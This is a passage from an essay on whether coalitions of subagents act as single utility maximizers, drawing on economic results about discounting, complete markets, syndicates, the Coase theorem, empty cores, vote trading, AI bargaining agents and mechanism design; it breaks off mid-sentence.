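The fix resembles the rule for beliefs. Each period, the agent multiplies each wish's weight by that wish's own discount factor. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. It is still maximizing the same sum as on the first day. A coalition that does this is an expected-utility maximizer over whole futures, with one utility function and weights fixed on the day of signing.

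The drawback is that the impatient member's influence fades. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, weights that start equal reach a ratio of 357 to 1 after ten periods. Pitis objects that the first day's preferences then determine every later choice, even if the members' wishes change, and suggests that each period the agent mix in some of the weights it would choose if it were starting fresh. In one test, the wish to play gradually turns into a wish to play once every ten days. An agent that keeps 98% of the inherited weights at each step plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for never adjusting the weights.

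### Jackson and Yariv's theorem and experiment

If a group tries to avoid these problems by agreeing on a constant discount factor between its members' factors, such as 0.7, it can refuse a change that both members want. Consider a change that adds 4.8 points now, removes 14 next period and adds 10 the period after. It is worth 4.8 − 12.6 + 8.1 = 0.3 to the patient member, whose factor is 0.9, and 4.8 − 7 + 2.5 = 0.3 to the impatient one, whose factor is 0.5. At a factor of 0.7 it is worth 4.8 − 9.8 + 4.9 = −0.1, so the group would refuse it.

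In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that every compromise factor has this defect. They consider groups whose members all experience the same stream of consumption. If the group's utility function is smooth, respects unanimity and is time consistent, its discount factor must be that of some member. If no two members share a discount factor, that member is a dictator. They also show that any weighted sum of the utilities of members with different discount factors is present-biased, meaning more impatient about immediate choices than about distant ones.

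The theorem uses a demanding definition of time consistency, which requires the group to rank two streams the same way after both are delayed by a period. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) calls this property stationarity and distinguishes it from sticking to a plan. The two are equivalent only if the group applies the same preferences afresh in every period. A group can take account of several members and never reverse a plan if its weights change over time in the right way. The theorem therefore rules out a coalition that re-applies fixed weights each period without reversing itself, but not one that keeps to its original weighted sum.

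Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment (*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, 2014) in which 60 people at UCLA acted as planners for others. Each planner made 38 choices between sets of payoffs for a group of three, and the payoffs reflected discount factors the experimenters had assigned. In one pair of choices, one member had a factor of 0.2, another had 0.9, and the third's payoff was always 80. The planner first chose between 105 tokens now and 160 a period later, then between the same amounts, each delayed by one period.

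| Option | Factor 0.2 | Factor 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 next period | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 next period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 in two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximizes the total takes the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later ones in the second. More than a third of the subjects did so. Over three such pairs of choices, Jackson and Yariv classed 75% of the subjects as present-biased and only one subject as time consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

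The "periods" in the experiment were token colours with different exchange rates, so nobody had to wait for anything, and in the main sessions subjects saw only the resulting payoffs. This kept the planners' own impatience out of the results, so the reversals came from how they added up other people's interests. But no planner had the chance to abandon an earlier plan, and the people affected could not bargain. The experiment is good evidence that people who weigh others' interests case by case violate stationarity, but it doesn't test whether members who could sign a contract at the start would choose one that prevents the reversals.

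## Markets of subagents and the representative agent

The debate about coalitions started from financial markets, and *Why Not Subagents?* has an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". A market is complete if people can trade a claim to every good in every possible event. For example, a trader could pay today for a banana that will be delivered next March only if it rains. Traders could also insure against anything that might make them poorer.

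Economists have long known that a complete market maximizes a weighted sum of its traders' utilities, as an efficient contract does. But the weights depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and real markets are incomplete.

### From prices to a weighted sum

Each trader takes prices as given and spends until the last dollar adds the same utility whichever good it buys. This amount, m, is the trader's marginal utility of income, so one more apple adds m times its price to the trader's utility. If we divide each trader's utility by their own m, one more apple adds its price, whoever gets it. Moving an apple from one trader to another therefore cannot raise the sum of these rescaled utilities. If every trader's utility has diminishing returns, larger reallocations can't either. The market allocation therefore maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, in which each trader's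 weight is 1/m.

*Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Negishi, 1960) uses this fact to prove that market equilibria exist. For any set of weights, some plan of production and consumption maximizes the weighted sum, and that plan implies a price for each good. At these prices, some consumers may spend more than their income and others less. Negishi's procedure lowers the weights of those who overspend and raises the weights of those who underspend. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that for some set of weights, everyone's spending equals their income, which makes the plan a market equilibrium.

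The proof also covers uncertainty if we count "a banana if it rains" and "a banana if it stays dry" as two goods. Constantinides (1982), in *Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and without Demand Aggregation*, applied the idea to asset prices. With the weights fixed at their equilibrium values, the largest weighted sum of utilities that any division of the goods can achieve depends only on the total supply of each good. This maximum therefore defines a utility function over the totals. An imaginary consumer who had this utility function and owned everything, called a representative agent, would value each asset at its market price. John Cochrane derives the result in the lecture notes *Aggregation, risk sharing, and pareto optimality* and notes that in a complete market the weights do not change over time.

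### Wealth sets the weights

Suppose two traders share a market with one apple and one banana, both divisible. The first always spends 80% of his wealth on apples and 20% on bananas, and the second does the reverse. If the first holds three quarters of the wealth, 65% of all spending goes to apples (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) and 35% to bananas. Since there is one of each fruit, an apple is worth 65/35, or 13/7, bananas.

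| First trader's share of wealth | Spending on apples | Price of an apple in bananas |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 65% | 13/7 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 1 |
| 1/4 | 35% | 7/13 |

Every row has the same traders, tastes and amounts of fruit, but an outsider inferring the market's preferences from its prices would get three different answers. The first trader's behaviour fits the utility function 0.8 ln(apples) + 0.2 ln(bananas), for which the marginal utility of income is 1 divided by wealth. His weight in Negishi's sum is therefore his wealth. In the top row, the representative agent's utility is 0.65 ln(apples) + 0.35 ln(bananas), which matches neither trader's. Argenziano and Gilboa's *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes such weights as following a "one dollar one vote" principle.

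Prices may not show who holds the wealth. In Soares's dialogue, Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms, and a mushroom costs three peppers whichever of them is rich. An outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. The market accepts if Alice owns nearly everything and refuses if Bob does. Soares replied that nobody should expect the market to have preferences over total peppers and mushrooms. It could have preferences over who gets what, so Alice gaining 25,000 peppers would be a different outcome from Bob gaining them. These are the right outcomes for a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, but they don't determine the weights.

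Trading can change the weights even if everyone starts equal. Soares had heard of such examples and wanted a simple one, which the fruit traders provide. Suppose each has half the wealth, and outsiders offer to trade any amount at 3 bananas per apple, then at 9, then at about 1.15. If the traders treat each offer as the last, they end up with a total of 1.70 apples and 1.70 bananas. If the outsiders instead offer 3 apples per banana, then 9, then 1.15, the totals are the same, but an apple is worth 0.87 bananas rather than 1.15. When the price of apples rises, the first trader gains more because he owns most of them, and the later fall in price reverses only part of his lead.

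Complete markets prevent this by letting traders insure their wealth in advance. Suppose there is one apple and one banana in total, and a fair coin will decide which of the two traders gets three quarters of each. Without insurance, the price of an apple will be 13/7 or 7/13 bananas, depending on the coin. If they can trade claims on the coin first, each will end up with half the wealth either way, and an apple will trade for one banana. The insurance benefits each trader as much as having 10% more of both fruits would. In this example, the contract that makes both traders better off also gives the market a stable utility function.

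### Syndicates

In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), Robert Wilson studied syndicates, which are groups that choose risky ventures together and divide the proceeds. He asked when a syndicate that divides the proceeds efficiently chooses ventures as if it were one person with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities.

If the members agree on the probabilities and keep their weights fixed, the group always acts as an expected-utility maximizer. For each sum of money, some division gives the highest weighted total of the members' utilities, and the group can use that total as its own utility for the sum. In Cochrane's example, two people have equal weights and one is twice as averse to risk as the other. The cautious one gets 0.5 units when there are 0.75 to share, 1 when there are 2, and 2 when there are 6. The cautious member therefore gets most of the money in bad times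 but less than half in good ones. The group's aversion to risk lies between theirs.

If the members' beliefs differ, the answer depends on their utility functions. Suppose Alice and Bob, with their forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 for rain, both have logarithmic utility for money. With equal weights, Alice gets 80% of the proceeds if it rains and Bob gets 80% if it stays dry. The pair then ranks ventures exactly as one person with logarithmic utility would if they put the chance of rain at 0.5. The impossibility theorems of the last section still hold, because this ranking covers only the venture's total earnings, not who receives them.

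Now suppose Bob is paired with Carol, who thinks the chance of rain is 0.5 and whose utility is the square root of her money. Carol takes a growing share of each extra dollar as the total rises, and each member's beliefs count in proportion to their share of that dollar. The pair therefore acts as if the chance of rain were close to Bob's 0.2 for small sums and close to Carol's 0.5 for large ones, so no single probability fits its choices over both.

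Wilson concluded that a group with different beliefs acts like one person if and only if each member's share in each event is a linear function of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius found that the "only if" is wrong in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (1981) and published the correction in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983). Their counterexample is like adding Carol to Alice and Bob, who together act like one person who puts the chance of rain at 0.5. Carol also puts it at 0.5, so the three of them still act like one person, even though Carol's share is not linear.

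Because of this, the order in which subagents merge matters. If Alice and Bob merge first, they can tell Carol their joint utility function and probabilities, and she needs to know nothing else about them. Bob and Carol have no such summary to give Alice if they merge first, even though all three together would have one. A coalition can therefore act like a single maximizer even when some of the smaller coalitions inside it do not.

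These results about syndicates apply to groups that agree on how to share the proceeds before they know which ventures will be available. Agreeing in advance amounts to fixing the weights.

### Total demand and the representative individual

In most markets the weights can change, because people own goods and skills, so a change in prices also shifts wealth. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that we can then infer little about total demand from the fact that every consumer maximizes utility. Kirman (1992) explains Debreu's version in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* It concerns rules that give a market's net purchases of each good at each set of prices. If any such rule is continuous, depends only on relative prices, and always makes the value of purchases equal the value of sales, then some group of ordinary consumers would produce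 exactly that rule, at least if no price is too close to zero.

Such a market can choose x when it could have had y, and later choose y when it could have had x. A single consumer with stable textbook preferences never does this. Negishi's theorem still holds at each equilibrium, but the weights can differ from one equilibrium to the next. Kirman mentions a few exceptions. The market does behave like one consumer if every consumer divides spending in proportions that don't depend on income and each keeps a fixed share of total income. The fruit traders meet the first condition, but meet the second only as long as neither's share of total income grows.

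Kirman thought the representative individual deserved "a decent burial", partly because a policy may change whom the representative stands for. If stock exchanges require larger deposits from people who trade on credit, only some investors have to change their behaviour, and a representative fitted to the old market will mispredict the new one.

Another reason was that a representative can match everyone's total purchases and still disagree with all of them about what is better. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison 1997) gives an example in which income is equally distributed and the price of one good doubles. To compensate, every actual consumer would need total income to be 56% higher than the representative would. But the representative that Kirman and Jerison criticize here is any utility function that reproduces total demand, whereas a sum of individual utilities with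 positive weights cannot rank an outcome above one that everyone prefers to it. Subagents would have no reason to sign a contract that made their coalition act like Jerison's representative, so the example does not count against the kind of maximizer that efficient bargaining produces.

Jackson and Yariv (2020), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, impose a stricter condition, requiring the representative's utility for the aggregate to equal a weighted average of the utilities individuals get from their own shares. They find that this is possible only if everyone's utility is linear in the goods. If the equality must hold however the goods are divided, moving goods between people cannot change the weighted average, which rules out diminishing returns. Constantinides avoids this restriction by assuming that the market has already found the best division.

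These different definitions help explain a dispute in the comments. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* searched the economics literature with Ryan Kidd for a general proof that markets lack a utility function. They found none, and neither did anyone responding to a bounty. The commenter later wrote, with 90% confidence, that "representative agent" means the market's preferences resemble a typical individual's, so the term does not cover whether the market has a complete ranking.

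That is only one use of the term. Cochrane (2023), in *New York Times on HANK, and questions*, separates two bodies of theory that economists often confuse. One proves that a complete market has a representative agent, who may resemble nobody in it. The other, aggregation theory, gives the much stricter conditions under which the representative agent resembles the individuals. The commenter's definition fits only the second. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu results are also closer to the target of the search than the commenter suggested, since they show that a market's total demand may fit no utility function over total goods. However, they do not formalize Wentworth's claim about trading routes.

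### Missing markets and unclaimed profits

Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who deny that real markets have a representative agent, "why aren't you rich yet?" If a market lacks one, a third party could arrange a contract that fills the gaps in the traders' joint preferences and keep part of the gain. They expect most of the work to be designing and marketing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people.

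The fruit traders show where this is right. Before the coin toss, a broker who arranged the insurance could keep up to 9% of all the fruit without leaving either trader worse off. After the toss, the broker has nothing to sell, because the winner's three quarters and the price of 13/7 are already efficient. Any contract that moved the price back to 1 by sharing the wealth equally would leave the winner worse off. Denying that a market has one utility function for every distribution of wealth therefore doesn't imply that anyone has missed a profit. The challenge applies only to risks that people could still insure against, so it doesn't apply to being born poor, which nobody can insure against before birth.

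When markets are incomplete, some of those risks go uninsured and the weights shift as events unfold. In one possible case described in Cochrane's notes, the rich are less cautious and hold riskier assets, so they lose more in a downturn and the market as a whole becomes more cautious.

Incomplete markets may also allocate existing assets inefficiently. To test this, economists imagine a planner who can redistribute those assets but cannot create new ones. The planner can usually make everyone better off if there are several goods, but not if there is only one. Joseph Stiglitz showed in *The Inefficiency of the Stock Market Equilibrium* (1982) that, with several goods, a stock market is generally inefficient even by this standard. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved a general version of the result in *Existence, regularity, and constrained suboptimality of competitive allocations* (1986).

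Asset holdings affect later prices. Suppose apple growers are poor in wet years and cannot buy insurance against rain. If other people held more assets that pay off in wet years, they would spend more on apples then, and the higher price would help the growers when they are poor. Each investor is too small to move the price and so ignores this effect. A planner could change everyone's holdings at once and compensate those who would otherwise lose.

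This case is harder for the broker because the gain comes from many people changing their holdings together, and a grower who refuses to pay the broker still gets the higher price. The gain can therefore go uncollected even if everyone knows about it and the contracts cost nothing to draw up.

The evidence on how much incomplete insurance matters to whole economies is mixed. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy in which households cannot fully insure themselves and must either take a job or not work at all. A single household that made the same total choices would need a utility function that was unstable or lacked diminishing returns. Economists often find the same problems when they fit a single household's utility function to US data. Cochrane suspects that the complete-markets theorem is still a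 good approximation, and cites a study by Berger, Bocola and Dovis in which imperfect risk sharing accounts for only 7% of fluctuations in output on average. The same study attributes about a quarter of the fall in output from 2007 to 2009 to imperfect risk sharing. These percentages measure the effect on total output, whereas a broker's profit depends on what households would pay for the missing insurance.

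## Bargaining costs and bargains among three or more

The broker who insured the fruit traders could keep at most 9% of the fruit, so the deal was worth arranging only if arranging it cost less than that. The contract argument mostly leaves out such costs, which makes it close to the Coase theorem in economics. According to that theorem, people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient result whoever holds the legal rights at the start.

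### The farmer and the cattle-raiser

The idea comes from Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one example, a farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, and a neighbour's cattle stray onto the land and destroy $3 of it. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the farmer still earns $2. But the cattle-raiser would be better off paying the farmer anything less than $3 to leave the land empty, and the farmer would accept anything above $2. If the law does not make the cattle-raiser pay, the farmer's crop brings in only $9, so he stops planting it. The land ends up empty in both cases, and the law affects only who gets the money.

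The same reasoning applies to the size of the herd. Suppose a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays $3 in damages for keeping it. If he isn't liable, keeping it means giving up the $3 the farmer would have paid him to get rid of it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he makes the same decision about whether to keep it.

The economist George Stigler named the Coase theorem in 1966, and others have since stated it in dozens of ways, many of them inconsistent. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, gives a two-part version that he considers valid. First, if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, they will use resources efficiently, whoever starts with the rights. Second, they will also use resources in the same way whoever starts with the rights, but only under further conditions. Roughly, extra private goods must add to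 everyone's utility at the same constant rate, and a lack of wealth must not prevent anyone from showing how much they value something.

A subagent's veto is a right of this kind. The first part of the theorem implies that David and John would reach the Pareto frontier whichever of them held the vetoes. The point they reach may depend on who holds them, so a different allocation of vetoes could lead to different weights. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a coalition becomes efficient, but not that it keeps one set of weights for all its decisions.

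The Coase theorem does not say that real bargaining is free. According to Medema, Coase did not intend to offer a theorem. He wanted to show that the usual taxes and penalties for polluters were unnecessary in the frictionless world that economists then assumed, and he spent about two thirds of his article on the costs of coordination.

### Deals too small to be worth signing

Transaction costs are the costs of finding, negotiating, writing, checking and enforcing a contract. Coase argues that, with these costs, people trade rights only if the gain is greater than the cost of the trade. Otherwise the initial rights determine the outcome. He discusses an 1879 English case in which a doctor built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner's kitchen, then sued over the noise of the machinery. The court ruled for the doctor. If bargaining had been free, the confectioner could have bought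 the right to keep running the machinery whenever it was worth more to him than quiet was to the doctor. If bargaining cost more than they could gain from it, the court's ruling determined whether the machinery could run.

The pizza contract that keeps anchovy equally common gives each man r/2 points, where r is the chance that someone offers anchovy for mushroom. Suppose each man loses 0.02 points by negotiating and writing the contract. They will sign it if r is above 0.04 and keep their vetoes if r is lower. If one contract lasts for a hundred such evenings, they will sign it for any r above 0.0004. We should expect a long-lived coalition to settle the choices it meets often and leave some rare ones unsettled.

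These gaps do not make the coalition's behaviour dominated. Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy, but they compare having a contract with not having one and assume that making the contract costs nothing. If signing costs each member more than they gain from it, signing is dominated by not signing.

The number of possible deals also grows quickly. Five toppings allow 20 different swaps, counting each direction separately. If each of two people gives way on a different swap, they can choose from 380 deals. Ten people with 20 options have about 6.5 million such deals between pairs alone, and they can also form 1,013 groups of two or more. Most of the deals would be pointless, and someone has to find the useful ones among them.

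One way to reduce bargaining costs is to replace many bargains with one. Coase had argued earlier that firms exist partly because a manager can move people and materials around without negotiating each change. Subagents could similarly agree once to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities in every decision. They would avoid many small negotiations, but agreeing on the weights would be harder, because the weights affect every later decision. Coase also warns that administration has its own costs, especially when one organization has many different activities.

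A commenter on the contract argument raised another kind of cost. Subagents may have preferences about the bargaining itself, such as wanting to avoid the trouble of coordinating or disliking a particular way of randomizing. They might then prefer to leave their joint preferences incomplete. In the pizza example, if John's dislike of letting a random number decide who loses a veto amounts to 0.2 points, he will turn down a contract that would otherwise gain him 0.125. Such a dislike works like any other transaction cost, except that faster negotiators or cheaper lawyers would not reduce it.

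### Costs that come before the bargain

A deal can fail even if it is worth far more than it costs. Some costs arise before the bargaining starts, because the parties have to set aside time, study the law and work out what they could agree on. *Costly Coasian Contracts* (Anderlini and Felli, 1997) models two parties who can make a deal only if each first pays such a cost. Both can foresee how they will divide the gain, which depends on their bargaining strength, not on the money they have already spent.

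Suppose a deal would give Alice $97 and Bob $3, but only if each first spends $4 on preparation. Together they would spend $8 to gain $100, but Bob would lose $1, so he doesn't prepare, and Alice has no reason to prepare alone. The deal can also fail when only one of them needs to prepare. If they would split the $100 equally and preparation would cost either of them $60, neither will prepare, because whoever did would spend $60 to get $50.

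Alice might offer in advance to compensate Bob if he prepares. But this offer is itself a contract, and negotiating it will probably have its own preparation costs, say 10 cents for each of them. Alice needs to offer Bob only about $1 to get him to prepare for the main deal. He would then roughly break even on that deal but lose the 10 cents, so he doesn't prepare for this negotiation either. Anderlini and Felli prove that this failure is always a possible equilibrium, however small the second set of costs. It is also the only equilibrium that survives if the parties renegotiate whenever they would otherwise reach an inefficient result. Adding more contracts, each about the one before, may not help.

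*Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation* (1998) reaches a more pessimistic result in a related model. The parties can reach agreement only by threatening each other with wasteful punishments. If they can renegotiate to avoid the waste, the threats no longer work and the parties never agree, whatever the size of the transaction costs.

David and John could fail in the same way. If John gives up his veto for certain, both men gain as long as the chance that David gives up his is between 1/8 and 1/2. Suppose both know that John is the better haggler and will get David to accept a chance of 0.45. David would then gain 0.025 points and John 0.325. If preparing to negotiate costs each of them 0.05 points, David will not negotiate, even though at a chance of 1/4 each would gain 0.125, more than twice the cost.

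Alice and Bob would solve the problem if they could negotiate for free about everything, including who pays for the preparation. The problem is also less common if a stronger party gains by being generous, for example because the total to be divided depends on how the parties divide it. As with Thornley's objection about foresight, an outside designer could also get around the problem, in this case by setting David and John's odds for them.

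### When any two can leave the third

With three members, bargaining can break down even if it costs nothing. Suppose each member earns nothing alone, any two can earn 9 together, and all three can earn 12, with each group free to divide its earnings as it likes. If all three share equally, each gets 4, but two of them can leave and get 4.5 each. The third can then offer one of the pair 5 to change partners, keeping 4 for itself, and whoever is left out can make a similar offer.

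Every other division of the 12 also gives some pair a reason to leave. To prevent this, each of the three pairs would have to receive at least 9, which adds up to 27. But each member belongs to two pairs, so the amounts the pairs receive add up to only twice 12, or 24. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving. Here the core is empty, and it would stay empty unless all three together could earn at least 13.5.

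Vetoes prevent this problem. If any member can block what the other two do, no pair can gain anything by leaving, and the three can settle on any division that gives nobody less than zero. The problem therefore applies to coalitions in which some members can act without the rest, such as majority-rule committees, and not to the unanimous committees that *Why Subagents?* describes.

In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen challenged the Coase theorem with a case in which the core is empty. In their example, smoke from two factories, A and B, raises the costs of a laundry, C.

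| Who cooperates | Joint profit |
|---|---|
| A alone | $3,000 |
| B alone | $8,000 |
| C alone | $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
| All three | $40,000 |

The firms earn most if both factories close and the laundry has clean air. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, explain why the stability of this result depends on the law. If the factories are liable for the smoke, they close, because staying open would cost the laundry $16,000 and they can pay it at most $15,000. If they are not liable, the laundry has to pay them to close. The amounts each pair could earn on its own then add up to $82,000, more than twice the $40,000 all three earn together, so some pair can always do better by leaving the agreement. According to the Coase theorem, the firms will reach the efficient result under either law, but here that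 result is stable only if the factories are liable.

In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He supposed that pairs of firms kept making and breaking agreements, splitting the gain equally each time. After six rounds, their average profits had settled at about $4,333 for A, $9,333 for B and $25,333 for C. If the firms can foresee this, the laundry can offer A $4,750 and B $9,750 to close, and keep $25,500. This leaves all three better off. To make the agreement last, they can add penalties. A factory that reopened would pay the laundry $10,000 per period, and if the laundry made a separate deal with one factory, it would pay the other $20,000.

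If someone enforces the penalties, they protect a three-way agreement once the firms have signed it. But two members can sign a binding contract with each other first. In the earlier example, two of the three could commit to 4.5 each and then let the third in, sharing the extra 3 equally, so that the three end up with 5.5, 5.5 and 1. This is efficient, but the third member gets so little only because the other two signed first. If the frontier were curved, the order of signing would also affect the weights of the maximizer they became.

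Transaction costs can make an empty core more or less likely, and Guzzini and Palestrini show that the effect depends on how the costs grow with the size of the group. In the example, any pair can earn 9 before costs and all three members can earn 12. The core is empty because the group would need 13.5 to keep every pair from leaving. If every agreement costs 3 in total, however many people sign it, a pair earns 6 and all three earn 9. Each member can then take 3, and no pair can do better by leaving. If an agreement instead costs a fixed amount per member, the core stays empty, because the group's earnings and the amount it needs fall equally. If costs rise faster than the number of members, say 2 for a pair and 4 for all three, the group needs 10.5 but earns only 8, so the shortfall grows from 1.5 to 2.5.

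Wanting to avoid a reputation for breaking agreements can also keep members in a group. Guzzini and Palestrini prove that a three-way agreement, once reached, is stable if each agreement a firm breaks makes its later agreements expensive enough, but they do not prove that the firms will reach it.

Experiments suggest that an empty core causes problems in practice too. Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009), in *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, had people bargain in games with and without a core. The participants reached inefficient agreements and went in circles significantly more often when the core was empty, especially when property rights were unclear.

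### Vote trades that leave everyone worse off

Members of a committee can trade votes much as David and John trade vetoes. In 1973 the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams described a paradox of vote trading. Each trade benefits the two people who make it but can harm others, so if everyone trades, everyone can end up worse off than if nobody had traded.

Suppose three voters decide six bills by majority, and each pair can trade votes on a different two. Each member of the pair is outvoted by the other two voters on one of these bills. Getting their way on a bill is worth 2 to the outvoted member, 1 to the other member and 2 to the third voter. If the pair trade votes, each wins a bill worth 2 and loses one worth 1, while the third voter loses two bills worth 2 each.

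| Trades so far | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 with 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 with 2, 1 with 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| All three pairs | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both traders gain a point at every step, but by the end everyone has lost two. The three voters could agree not to trade, but any two of them would gain by breaking the agreement.

Casella and Palfrey (2021), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, tested a model in which pairs of voters exchange votes whenever both gain. In the model, trading always ends at a stable allocation, where no two voters can both gain from another trade. In the laboratory, vote allocations moved towards the stable ones, and individuals' final vote holdings were in line with the theory. A stable allocation can still be inefficient. The last row of the table is stable, but all three voters would rather return to the first row. People who are good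 at finding trades may therefore reach an inefficient result sooner.

Giving every member a veto does not fully protect them, because they can trade it away. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, extended the analysis to committees that need unanimity and found that a paradox remains. A member may trade away a veto for little in return because another member's veto already blocks the same proposal, and then lose out when that member trades theirs away too.

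David and John can't have this problem, because their contract has no third party to harm. In a larger coalition, a side deal that benefits everyone who signs it may still make other members worse off, so a series of such deals need not lead to the Pareto frontier. Wentworth and Lorell's argument that each contract improves on the last works only if every member affected by a contract agrees to it.

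### AI agents as cheap bargainers

If transaction costs keep coalitions from bargaining, AI agents may remove much of the obstacle, as Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of others. If a child has asthma, the family's agent could charge diesel trucks for driving past their home, and a truck's agent could decide at once whether to pay or take another route. The agents of ten thousand residents could form a group almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's pollution.

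Krier expects some people to hold out for absurd sums. He suggests that when a developer needs the consent of a whole neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software turn these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. (Whether they would enter their true minimum is a question about private information.) People who keep demanding very high prices could pay a tax on the amount they claim, so someone who says their property is worth $10 million in order to stop a development would be taxed on $10 million.

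Lower bargaining costs would clearly help with deals too small to be worth signing. If an agent cut the loss from signing the pizza contract from 0.02 points to 0.0002, David and John would sign it for offers a hundred times rarer. Lower costs would also help when they come before the bargain. Bob refused to spend $4 preparing for a bargain that would give him $3, but he would spend $1.

It would do less for coalitions of three or more, and might make them less stable. The core can be empty even without transaction costs, and agents that can form a group quickly can also leave it quickly. In the example where any agreement cost 3, that cost kept the three members together. Without it, they could earn 12 together instead of 9, but any two could again do better by leaving.

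People also have to choose which agents will bargain for them, and they may choose badly even if the agents work well. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a game played before the bargaining. In an invented example, two parties each choose a strong, expensive model or a weak, cheap one. The second party can also use a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the bargaining more efficient but shifts power towards that party. The payoffs are below, with the first party's listed first.

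| Second party's choice | First party picks strong model | First party picks cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong model, with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model, with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first party does better with the cheap model, and the second does better with the cheap model and the tool, regardless of what the other does. They end up with 3.90 each, although both would have done better with strong models and no tool. If a platform banned the tool, both would still choose cheap models, and the first party would get 4.62 and the second 3.85. The total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party would lose slightly and so would not agree to the ban without compensation.

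The parties may also fail to choose agents that can communicate. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, one party prefers its agent to negotiate in ordinary language and the other prefers a fixed format. If both choose the same format, the party that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they choose different formats, each loses 2. In one equilibrium, each party chooses at random, picking its preferred format with probability 7/12. The formats then fail to match about half the time, and the parties' combined payoff averages about 1.8, compared with 8 when the formats match. A mediator could fix this by tossing a fair coin and telling both parties which format to use. Neither would gain by ignoring the advice, and each would get 4 on average.

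## Private information about what each subagent wants

Under Krier's scheme, homeowners state the lowest payment they would accept, and someone who would accept $10,000 may ask for $20,000. Subagents have the same incentive to exaggerate whenever a contract depends on what they say they want. In the pizza contract where John always waives his veto, Soares's rule sets David's chance of waiving halfway between the lowest John will accept, 1/8, and the highest David will accept, 1/2. If David claims that anchovy is worth 5 to him instead of 3, his highest acceptable chance appears to be 1/3. The rule then sets his chance of waiving at 11/48 instead of 5/16, which raises his true expected utility from 2.09 to 2.14.

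This lie only shifts part of the gain from John to David. When the parties don't know whether there is a gain, lying can prevent deals that both would want.

### A mediator who splits the difference

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) gives an example in which a seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Both can gain from a trade unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. A mediator asks for their values and, if both can gain, recommends the price halfway between them.

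Suppose the buyer is honest and the object is worth $0 to the seller. If the seller admits this, he gets $10 or $50 with equal probability, for an average of $30. If he claims it is worth $80 to him, he can sell only to a buyer who values it at $100, but the price is then $90 and he averages $45, so he lies.

To discourage lying, the mediator has to make such claims risky. In the plan that loses the fewest good trades, a seller who claims $80 sells to a buyer who reports $100 only five times in six, at a price that gives him no profit if his claim is true. The same terms apply to a buyer who claims $20. A seller whose value is $0 then averages $33.33 whether or not he tells the truth. Deterring lies this way leaves a 1/12 chance that the pair misses a trade both would want.

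A more elaborate bargaining procedure cannot improve on this, because of a result called the revelation principle. For any procedure in which people would lie, a mediator could instead ask them for the truth, work out the lies they would have told, and carry out the result those lies would have produced. Nobody would gain by lying to this mediator, so any limit on procedures that give people no reason to lie also applies to all other procedures.

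Who owns the object at the start affects efficiency here, though under the Coase theorem it shouldn't. If the person who values it at $20 or $100 were the owner, the mediator could propose a price of $50, and the object would always go to whoever valued it more. Myerson therefore sees the need to keep people honest as one source of Coase's transaction costs.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

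Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure for selling one object can meet all of these conditions:

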